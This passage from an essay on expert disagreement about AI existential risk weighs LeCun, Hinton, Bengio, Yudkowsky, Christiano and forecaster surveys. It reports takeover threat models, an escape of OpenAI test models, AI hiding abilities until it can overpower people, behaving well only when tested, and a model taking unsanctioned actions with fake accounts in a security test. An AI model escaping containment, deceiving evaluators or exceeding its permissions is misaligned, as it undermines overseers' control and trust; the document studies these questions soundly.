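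A more plausible version is that the companies want to control the market. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. On 22 November 2026 LeCun wrote on X that Dario Amodei had long exaggerated the dangers so that governments would ban open models, which anyone can download, and "he would stay in control". Strict rules on open models would help a company that keeps its own models closed. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist'*, reports that Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban. LeCun has also called Amodei "completely deluded", which would mean that Amodei is sincere. Both accusations could be partly true, since people often come to believe what benefits them.

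Michael I. Jordan, an eminent machine-learning researcher and emeritus professor at Berkeley, suspects a different financial motive. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that AI companies planning to go public want an excuse to give shareholders when they miss their targets, namely that they were saving humanity.

If executives would give the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, a modest person should give those warnings no weight. That excludes Amodei and Sam Altman, but leaves many others who have warned of the danger. The University College London survey offers a rough test of how much commercial interest matters. If it explained most of the worry, company researchers should have named existential risk more often than university researchers. Karanam found that about the same share of each group named it, and that company researchers were more likely to say the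 public worries too much about AI. The test is rough because few respondents can have worked at the handful of companies whose leaders talk about extinction.

People who resigned are harder to dismiss. Jacob Coxon attacked the companies he had worked for, which did nothing to help them sell their products. Jordan replies that young people who resign already have their stock options, enjoy the attention and can feel virtuous. That is a reason not to treat the resignation as a pure sacrifice, but Coxon still gave up his future pay, and anyone who holds shares in an AI company loses money if the public turns against it. Marcus, a more careful sceptic, defends Coxon against personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies think, but doesn't accept that they are right.

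Academics have less to gain, though some do have something to gain. Yoshua Bengio now leads LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. According to Fortune (2026), its backers include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), both of which fund work on existential risk. But Bengio signed the public warnings of 2023 before LawZero existed, and he was already one of the most honoured people in his field. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers. Stuart Russell began warning about them before there was much money in doing so.

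LeCun also has a financial interest. He is the executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is trying to overcome the limits he sees in today's AI and will find investors more easily if they believe that his rivals' methods are a dead end. A reader who ignores everyone with money at stake has to ignore LeCun too. That leaves people such as Jordan on one side and Hinton, Bengio and Russell on the other, and the reader has to look at their reasons.

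### LeCun's reasons

LeCun's main reason is that today's AI is not capable enough to be dangerous. In May he told Axios that it was "still not very good at reasoning" and would not reach human level for quite a while. In October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. According to Park's (2026) Korean report for iNews24, he argued there that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, and that it does not understand the physical world. He expected progress to be gradual, so no AI with superhuman powers would suddenly appear.

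The two exceptions, mathematics and software, matter because people use both to build AI. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. An AI would not need to understand kitchens or traffic to start this process. LeCun may still be right that it would soon run into limits, but the weaknesses he lists do not show this.

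LeCun's argument is also more about when dangerous AI will arrive than whether it would be safe. AMI Labs is trying to build systems that understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next. If it succeeds, he will no longer be able to say that AI is too limited to threaten anyone, and will have to rely on his other claim in Seoul, that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet. But engineers learned to make jets safe partly by investigating crashes, which would be impossible after an accident that ended humanity.

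LeCun thinks the escape of OpenAI's test models was "totally preventable". He says the models did what their operators had asked, and the barriers around them were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan also blames bad engineering, and says no chemical engineer would allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. They are probably right that better engineers would have prevented the escape. But LeCun also thinks many AI companies do not understand computer security, and Jordan calls the people in charge "libertarian lunatics". If they are right about that, the world is depending on careless people to contain AI systems, which is safe only while the systems are weak.

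### What LeCun has to explain

LeCun has called fears of extinction "preposterous" and compared them to an "apocalyptic cult", as TIME's *Yann LeCun* records. Hinton and Bengio, who shared his Turing Award, know the technology as well as he does and have argued with him in public for years, so they have heard his reasons. Bengio was still warning of "huge dangers" in November 2026, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. By Lewis's standard, LeCun should ask what makes him better placed to judge than they are.

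LeCun's usual explanations for worry about AI don't fit Hinton and Bengio. He blames the worry inside AI companies on "paranoia" spread by effective altruism, but Hinton and Bengio were famous scientists long before that movement existed. A wish to sell AI models can't explain why Hinton left Google, either. LeCun was right about neural networks during the decades when other researchers mocked his ideas, but this does not favour him over Hinton and Bengio, who backed neural networks in those years too.

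Jordan tries to explain Hinton's view more specifically. He says Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that computers can reproduce it, and that many copies could pool what they learn and so become superintelligent. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. His doubt about the first is well founded, because scientists are far from understanding the brain. But companies already run many copies of the same model, and an AI could become dangerous without working like a brain. Jordan also admits that Bengio is "a little different", because Bengio does practical work on safety, and Jordan doesn't say where Bengio's reasoning goes wrong.

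LeCun can therefore explain why he disagrees with his peers, but neither he nor they can explain why the other side remains unconvinced. But dismissing the serious-risk claim takes more confidence than accepting it. If an outsider treats LeCun's estimate as zero and Hinton's as 10 per cent, the figure Hinton called reasonable in September, giving them equal weight produces 5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, the outsider would have to give LeCun's estimate more than nine times as much weight as Hinton's.

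## Pessimism about alignment held against other safety researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares trust their own judgement over that of less worried colleagues, including people who have worked on alignment for years, much as Yann LeCun trusts his over that of more worried ones. By 2022 Yudkowsky was telling readers that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, a view that is unusual even among safety researchers. Paul Christiano, for example, has studied Yudkowsky's arguments closely and accepts many of them, yet puts the risk far lower, so inattention cannot explain the disagreement.

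### From *AGI Ruin* to the book

Yudkowsky set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which he introduced as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". The list has more than forty points, and the version on MIRI's website begins with the ideas behind them. An AI can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so intelligence will not make it kind. Whatever its goal is, it will do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Most safety researchers accept these ideas but are less sure of Yudkowsky's next claim, that developers will fail to give the AI a goal it could pursue without killing everyone.

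Developers train a model by adjusting it whenever its outputs score badly. This shapes what the model does in the situations they test, but Yudkowsky thinks it leaves the model's goals largely to chance. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors only for leaving descendants, and for a long time their desires served that end well enough. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception. Their abilities still worked in the new environment, but their desires no longer served the original end. He expects the same of AI, because a mind can correct its false beliefs by observing reality in any environment, while nothing comparable corrects its goals.

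Developers also cannot safely practise on models capable enough to be dangerous, so they have to train weaker ones and hope that the good behaviour lasts as the models become more capable. But a model that understood its situation might behave well only until it could overpower people. Looking inside the model might help, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody can yet read a plan in its billions of numbers, and that training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts may produce bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He calls the moment when a model first becomes able to kill everyone the "first critical try". If alignment failed then, nobody would survive to learn from the failure.

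He does not think alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would also settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks researchers are not on course to manage even that in time. Time is short because of competition. He expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can, so a single careful company would have to use its AI for something drastic enough to stop the rest. An AI that could do that would itself be dangerous.

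According to *AGI Ruin*, restraint by the big developers only buys time unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments for roughly that kind of halt. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Because this claim is conditional, a reader who accepts it can still expect to survive if they think governments will act in time.

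### What Christiano accepts and rejects

Christiano answered Yudkowsky the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also agrees that there may be no fire alarm, that AI will become far more capable than people, and that no existing alignment plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. The disagreements mostly concern what researchers will be able to learn and do before the critical moment.

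| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers learn about alignment from weaker models? | Only partly, because many problems first appear in dangerous ones | Yes, a lot, though nothing forces companies to wait for the lessons |
| How will AI's abilities grow? | Probably in fast jumps that break several safeguards at once | More gradually, with slightly less impressive systems coming first |
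| Can AI help to solve alignment? | Not safely, because people could not check the work of an AI able to do it | Yes, because checking research is much easier than doing it |
| Is evolution a good guide to training? | Yes, as the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence | Only a weak one, because people can shape training deliberately |

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. If someone carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he expects they would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. He says the method might well break down far beyond current human abilities, which is a large concession because superintelligence would be at that level. But on his view, developers would still have a long period in which their methods work and AI can help them find better ones.

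He also doubts that an AI would hide its abilities for years while waiting to strike. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, so training would weed out a model that held back. This is a good reason to expect visible progress in research and engineering, but a weaker reason to expect to see abilities that developers do not test or do not want the model to show.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how the individual chances combine. Yudkowsky lists many obstacles and thinks failure at almost any of them is fatal. Christiano points out that there are many routes to success and that people need only one. To use invented numbers, if researchers must overcome ten independent obstacles and have an 80 per cent chance at each, they succeed about 11 per cent of the time. If they instead need only one of five independent approaches to work, and each has a 20 per cent chance,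 they succeed about 67 per cent of the time. Neither calculation is realistic, because one hidden flaw could defeat several approaches at once, and one good idea could remove several obstacles. But someone can agree with Yudkowsky about how hard each problem is and still reach a very different estimate of the overall chance of success.

Christiano says that he states most of his disagreements without argument, so his list does not prove that alignment is manageable. He repeatedly calls Yudkowsky's position "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and he can support the charge of overconfidence, the easier of the two, without such proof. Near-certainty of doom requires confidence in every important step, so a person can reject it just by having reasonable doubts about a few of them.

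### Why Yudkowsky does not average

Gregory Lewis would advise Yudkowsky to treat his colleagues' lower estimates as evidence that he had made a mistake. Yudkowsky declined to do this in late 2021, in long written discussions with Christiano and other safety researchers, including Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. He argued that any mind able to achieve difficult results in many fields would have to choose actions for their consequences, which would make it hard to correct. Ngo saw some merit in the idea but wanted to know what successful advance predictions it had led to.

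Yudkowsky traced part of the disagreement to modest epistemology. He heard requests for predictions as a demand to justify claiming an insight that others lacked, like the demand for a "hero license" that he had mocked in 2017. Ngo was an odd target for that complaint, since he said he shared many of Yudkowsky's frustrations with modesty. Ngo could not tell whether Yudkowsky found the theory so compelling because he understood it better or because he had different intuitions about how far to trust abstract theories. Asking for predictions was a sensible way to find out, even for someone who rejected modesty completely.

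Yudkowsky did not count most of his colleagues as equals on alignment because he thought they lacked a skill. He believed the typical effective altruist could not tell a deep theory from empty talk, having never discovered a simple pattern behind many different cases and then applied it correctly to a new one. He also distrusted the way people entered the field. According to *AGI Ruin*, almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and the field could not recognise real progress if someone made it. He took it as a bad sign that nobody else had written a list like his.

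This reasoning can be consistent with Lewis's rules, under which people give less weight to the views of those less well placed to judge. But the skill that Yudkowsky finds missing in his colleagues is largely the ability to see what he sees. If he can give their views less weight because they don't see it, no amount of disagreement will count against him. A fair test of who is equally well placed to judge has to rest on something outside the dispute.

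Christiano looked for such a test. He compares the disagreement to one between two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem, who would settle it by trying to prove the theorem. If Yudkowsky's intuitions come from twenty years of evidence, Christiano argues, they should help him predict the near future better than people who lack them. Christiano offered to make competing forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky had once issued a similar challenge to a panel of AI researchers. He can reply that his theory is mainly about machines far more capable than today's. That may be true, but it means nobody has been able to check whether his confidence is justified.

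One commenter on Christiano's reply, who had debated Yudkowsky, noted how often Yudkowsky had said his ideas were hard to explain. The commenter thought someone who understood the ideas well enough to justify such confidence would have found them easier to explain. Another commenter had privately written a list of objections to *AGI Ruin* and found it overlapped heavily with Christiano's. For a modest reader, two lists written separately are better evidence than one list that many people agree with.

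Yudkowsky asked the second commenter, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did. He also said the field's tone had become gloomier just as quickly after he was the first to say that everybody would die. If he is right, the opinions safety researchers state in public partly follow whoever speaks first, so averaging them is less informative than it seems.

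### Garfinkel's case against deferring to him

Some people were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate because it was his. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued against this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than they would give the estimate of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He worried that exaggerated estimates would frighten newcomers, draw money away from work on other dangers and make the community look like a cult. He also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to defer to him.

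Two of Garfinkel's examples are forecasts that failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected powerful nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, by 2010 at the latest. He thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". His institute was also designing a programming language called Flare for this purpose, and advertised it as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

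The next example is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write a program that could rewrite itself and soon overpower the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thinks that later progress, which has used enormous amounts of computing power and data, fits Hanson's view better. He admits that Hanson did not foresee modern methods either, and had praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

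Garfinkel's remaining examples depend more on his own judgement. He says that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent, based on arguments that still had large gaps. He also criticises the "coherence arguments" that Yudkowsky later used to conclude that advanced AI will pursue goals relentlessly. They rest on a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single score. Shah had objected that almost any behaviour maximises some score, so we learn very little from this. Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken his failed forecasts into account.

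Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record was "at best fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high. He therefore accepted that the risk was serious but not that doom was likely. He warned readers that he had picked the examples because they were unfavourable to Yudkowsky, and that there was about a 50 per cent chance he would later want to correct something.

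### The replies to Garfinkel

Ngo objected strongly. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but called him one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. People who say little that is new rarely make embarrassing forecasts, so he considered a mixed record "the price of entry". He also warned against rewarding people for sounding calibrated. Those who report all-things-considered credences, which take other people's opinions into account, would look more sensible than those who report their own views, and soon everyone would be deferring to people who were themselves deferring. Lewis had given a similar warning in his defence of modesty.

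Ngo recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his worldview substantial weight. His example was a proposal to fund an organisation that would help Yudkowsky work, whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. If Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90 per cent chance and everyone else gives them 10, a funder might halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45, give it 30 per cent of the weight and give everyone else's the remaining 70. The result is 20.5 per cent, about double what the funder would have used without him. Ngo thought a factor of two rarely determines whether a grant is worthwhile.

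Shah answered that other decisions are far more sensitive to the chance of doom from AI. Someone working to prevent extinction by pandemic achieves nothing lasting if AI kills everyone. If the chance of doom is 99.99 per cent, which Shah guessed was roughly Yudkowsky's view, the work is 10,000 times less valuable. If it is below 50 per cent, as Shah thought, the work loses less than half its value. Ngo's correction would remove most of this difference, because it is meant to change figures like a 0.01 per cent chance of survival. But a reader who adopted Yudkowsky's number without the correction would abandon almost every other cause.

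In the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that Yudkowsky might be an unusually innovative thinker, but said this did not make his probabilities unusually trustworthy. The distinction is sound, since a person can be well placed to say which dangers deserve study but not how likely they are. Garfinkel recommended Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* as more useful overall than his own essay. He later added links to a clarification from Shah about coherence arguments and to his own reflections on what the essay had got right and wrong.

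### Wrong about the form of AI

Yudkowsky's forecasting errors weaken some steps of his argument more than others. If a basement team could turn a harmless program into a superintelligence within days, nobody would get any practice before the critical try. Instead, large companies have built increasingly capable systems over years, which gives researchers something to study. A reader who accepted *AGI Ruin* because they expected such a sudden jump should therefore be less convinced.

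Other steps do not depend on who builds the AI or how much computing power it takes. For example, a trained model might acquire goals that its makers did not choose, whether they work in a basement or at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky's mistake about the form of AI may have made him too optimistic, because a programmer who writes an AI by hand at least knows what goal the code contains, while nobody can read a trained network's goal directly. By 2022 he was writing about trained networks, and much of *AGI Ruin* concerns this problem.

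The errors are most relevant to his level of confidence. The early forecasts, like *AGI Ruin*, relied on long chains of abstract reasoning about something without precedent. When such chains have failed before, a reader has reason to lower an estimate of 99 per cent, even without knowing which step is wrong. Garfinkel's selection of examples exaggerates the problem, though. Yudkowsky has also recalled critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, though nowhere near superintelligent, later made great progress on that problem.

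### How far to move towards an early outlier

The effective altruism community had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this much stronger evidence than anything in Garfinkel's essay. A modest researcher should take this seriously, although many effective altruists are not safety researchers. If people keep moving towards someone's views as they learn more, they may do so again, so it makes sense to move part of the way now.

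But Yudkowsky was early mainly in claiming that AI poses a serious risk, which Christiano, Ngo and Garfinkel all accept. Being right about that is a reason to trust him over people who ignored the danger. It is a much weaker reason to trust him over people who share his concern but doubt that doom is likely. Garfinkel also reports that many safety researchers had become less convinced of Yudkowsky's view that AI would improve very suddenly.

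Suppose, for illustration, that nine safety researchers put the risk at 10 per cent and one other puts it at 99 per cent. A modest person who weights them equally gets about 19 per cent, nearly twice what the nine believe. Giving the outlier double weight for having been early raises the figure to about 26 per cent. The average reaches 50 per cent only if the outlier gets more than seven times as much weight as each of the others. Modesty can therefore be a reason to take Yudkowsky's pessimism into account, but it is very unlikely to lead anyone to conclude that doom is likely while most safety researchers reject that claim.

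Even the 19 per cent may give Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. Many safety researchers have known his arguments for years, and if their figures are all-things-considered credences, they already include some weight for his opinion. Their own estimates may also be too low if they find it unpleasant to believe that their work will fail, or too high if, as Garfinkel suspects, people enter the field because they are unusually worried. None of this gives a modest person a clear reason to treat one researcher's estimate as decisive.

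### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Christiano's estimates are informative partly because he has long been less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Chivers says Christiano has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at around 10 per cent and agreed that this was lower than many people worried about AI would say.

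On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His all-things-considered estimates were 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, though he warned that they did not come from a precise model. He thought that AI research could be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years, and that AI might make more algorithmic progress in the six months after that than it had in nearly a decade.

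He also wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. This is close to the conditional claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though less certain that people would die. He still thinks developers can lower the risk by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence and improving their methods. They disagree largely about whether anyone can make alignment robust enough in time.

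In November he sounded more alarmed. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His estimate may not have changed much since September, because his figure then, 4 per cent, is also closer to 10 than to 1 when measured as a ratio. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) makes it look as if the estimate had more than doubled in two months. He did cite new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

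Christiano gave about a one in three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down, and said that racing ahead without precautions would put the risk of a takeover significantly above 10 per cent. If superintelligence were the only route to a takeover, these figures would imply more than a 30 per cent chance of losing control once someone built it without precautions. That is alarming, but it could still be far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that apart from the timing, the world Christiano described was remarkably close to one he might have described in 2016. Much of Christiano's alarm therefore seems to come from how soon he expects the danger, not from accepting more of *AGI Ruin*.

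Christiano is less hopeful about current methods than his reputation might suggest. According to Patel, he thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they rapidly improve. In 2022 he argued that people could check such a solution more easily than invent it. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI clever enough to find the solution could also produce a false one that people would accept. If he is right, people could not rely on AI systems to solve the problem, which is Christiano's main hope.

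### Low risk from models that are still limited

METR, the evaluation organisation, has examined how well Anthropic can support its claims about alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment, based partly on experience with earlier models. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of inference because he expects some problems to appear only in more capable systems. Anthropic acknowledged among the limitations of its analysis that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

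Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July, as the company claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They found the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything.

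The low risk does not favour either camp, since Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect weak models to be unable to take over. Christiano's hopes would have gained more support if METR had found the models safe because training had given them the right goals, and Yudkowsky's pessimism would have gained more from strong evidence that training had failed. METR instead concluded that Anthropic had not shown enough to be confident, which is worrying on either view because the models are improving.

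Limited capability may not keep risk low for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

### What evidence would separate the two camps

Yudkowsky expects even a badly misaligned AI to behave well while it is too weak to win, so he would treat good behaviour by current models as weak evidence that they are aligned. People who agree that AI may soon become extremely powerful still dispute how much weight to give this behaviour. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how relevant it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

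A better test is whether a method that fixes a problem in one model keeps working, without further adjustment, in much more capable ones. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from such experiments, while Yudkowsky expects many fixes to break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix has a 90 per cent chance of lasting if Christiano is right and a 50 per cent chance if Yudkowsky is right. Someone who starts out thinking each equally likely to be right should become 64 per cent confident in Christiano's view if the fix lasts, but 83 per cent confident in Yudkowsky's if it breaks. It would take several lasting fixes, each for a different problem, to outweigh one failure.

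Researchers also have to know why a model behaved well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models knew they were being tested. Christiano's view would gain support if researchers could measure and remove a model's awareness of being tested and still find the better behaviour. If the improvement disappeared, Yudkowsky's warning about outward behaviour would look much stronger.

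The dispute over whether people can check an AI's alignment research is also partly testable. One team could plant subtle errors in AI-produced research, and another could try to find them with help from other AI systems. Christiano's hope would become more credible if the second team kept finding the errors as the AIs grew more capable than its members. If its success rate fell steadily, developers would have reason to stop before relying on AI to solve alignment.

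Yudkowsky could still reply that none of these models was dangerous enough to count. That reply would be more persuasive if he said beforehand which results he expected at each level of ability. Similarly, Christiano expects people to learn from failures, so he should be able to say which failures would convince him that they were not learning fast enough.

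## Which experts to defer to

A modest outsider who sees Yudkowsky, Christiano and LeCun disagree must first decide whose opinions count. Gregory Lewis advises believing what the experts converge on, but several groups are plausible experts on AI existential risk, and they have not converged. In 2022 superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. In 2026 a gathering of AI safety leaders put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25 per cent. Two people who both follow Lewis's advice but defer to different groups could end up with one credence more than 65 times the other.

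| Group | Date | Answers | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction, or reduces the population below 5,000, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 29 | The same | 3% |
| Machine-learning researchers (AI Impacts survey) | 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline | 5% |
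| Forecasting panel of AI experts | 2026 | Panel of over 300 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| Safety researchers, broader sample | 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| Safety leaders | 2026 | 59 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% |
| Safety researchers, narrower sample | 2021 | 44 | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% |

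Part of the difference arises because some questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction, while others cover only extinction. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The safety leaders' question also did not mention AI, so their answers include any risk they saw from nuclear war or pandemics.

The tournament's participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction. Rose Hadshar reports their estimates in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and AI experts gave 12 per cent. These figures are four to six times as high as their estimates for extinction. The two tournament groups are the only ones in the table that answered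 the same question, and their estimates of extinction differ by a factor of eight.

The choice of whom to count as an AI expert also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the Institute's newer panel gave almost the same catastrophe a 5 per cent chance in mid-2026. The lower figure is probably due to the panel's different members, who include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. It would be surprising if experts had simply become less worried, since AI had advanced a long way in the preceding four years.

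### What safety researchers estimate

The 25 per cent figure comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on extinction risks and AI safety. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The mean was 34 per cent, above the median because nine people gave 70 per cent or more. Half the answers fell between 14 and 50 per cent. Nobody gave less than 5 per cent, so even the least worried of them accepted the serious-risk claim, but most did not think doom was likely.

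One critic of the survey estimated that the people invited represented only about 30 per cent of the thinking on AI safety and extinction risk, and said the organisers had chosen them partly for sharing the outlook of effective altruism. Another thought that any meeting of that size has a few original thinkers among many others. Correcting for these problems could move the figure either way, since including more people from MIRI would probably raise it and including more academic machine-learning researchers would probably lower it.

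Two surveys from 2021 show how much the results can depend on who is asked. In one, a MIRI employee surveyed researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations. The median respondent gave a 30 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 70 per cent among respondents from MIRI and 26 per cent among those from OpenAI.

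The other 2021 survey covered more organisations and found a median of only 10 per cent, although its question also included catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. Of the respondents who named an employer, one in 43 worked at MIRI, compared with five in 27 in the first survey. The format may also have made low answers seem normal, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing, selection and anchoring as weaknesses of expert surveys, and all three could have contributed here.

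A reader who defines the expert group narrowly enough can get almost any answer. Someone who deferred only to the MIRI respondents in 2021 would have concluded that doom was likely, but those respondents worked for an organisation known for that belief.

### How a layperson can choose

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a layperson can choose between disagreeing experts without being able to judge their technical reasoning. He suggests looking at how well each expert answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them, what interests or biases they might have, and how often they have been right before. He thinks the record of past success may be the most useful, because a layperson can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, anyone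 can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

A modest person who applies these tests must still judge which records are relevant and which biases are serious. But it is easier to judge whether a forecaster was right about last year than whether a superintelligent machine would keep the goals its makers gave it.

### Who had the better of the argument

If either the experts or the superforecasters had clearly better arguments, organised debate might have persuaded the other group. The Forecasting Research Institute held such a debate among 169 people from June to October 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, then revised them over four stages while working in teams. The organisers offered prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *The Extinction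 Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups shared.

The two groups still disagreed at the end. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others would be, and that their forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and his colleagues think these findings fit people looking for evidence to confirm what they already believe, especially when events won't soon prove them wrong. A more charitable explanation for the second finding is that these people may think only very advanced AI is dangerous, which would also lead them to give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and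 alarming ones for later.

The quality of the debate may have been uneven. One participant recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that it was barely better than ordinary internet conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a more intensive debate about AI alone in April and May 2023, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. The concerned experts were recommended by effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

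The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the debate was not why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

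Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as humans did on most continents. Both observations are true, and neither group could show that the other had started from the wrong one.

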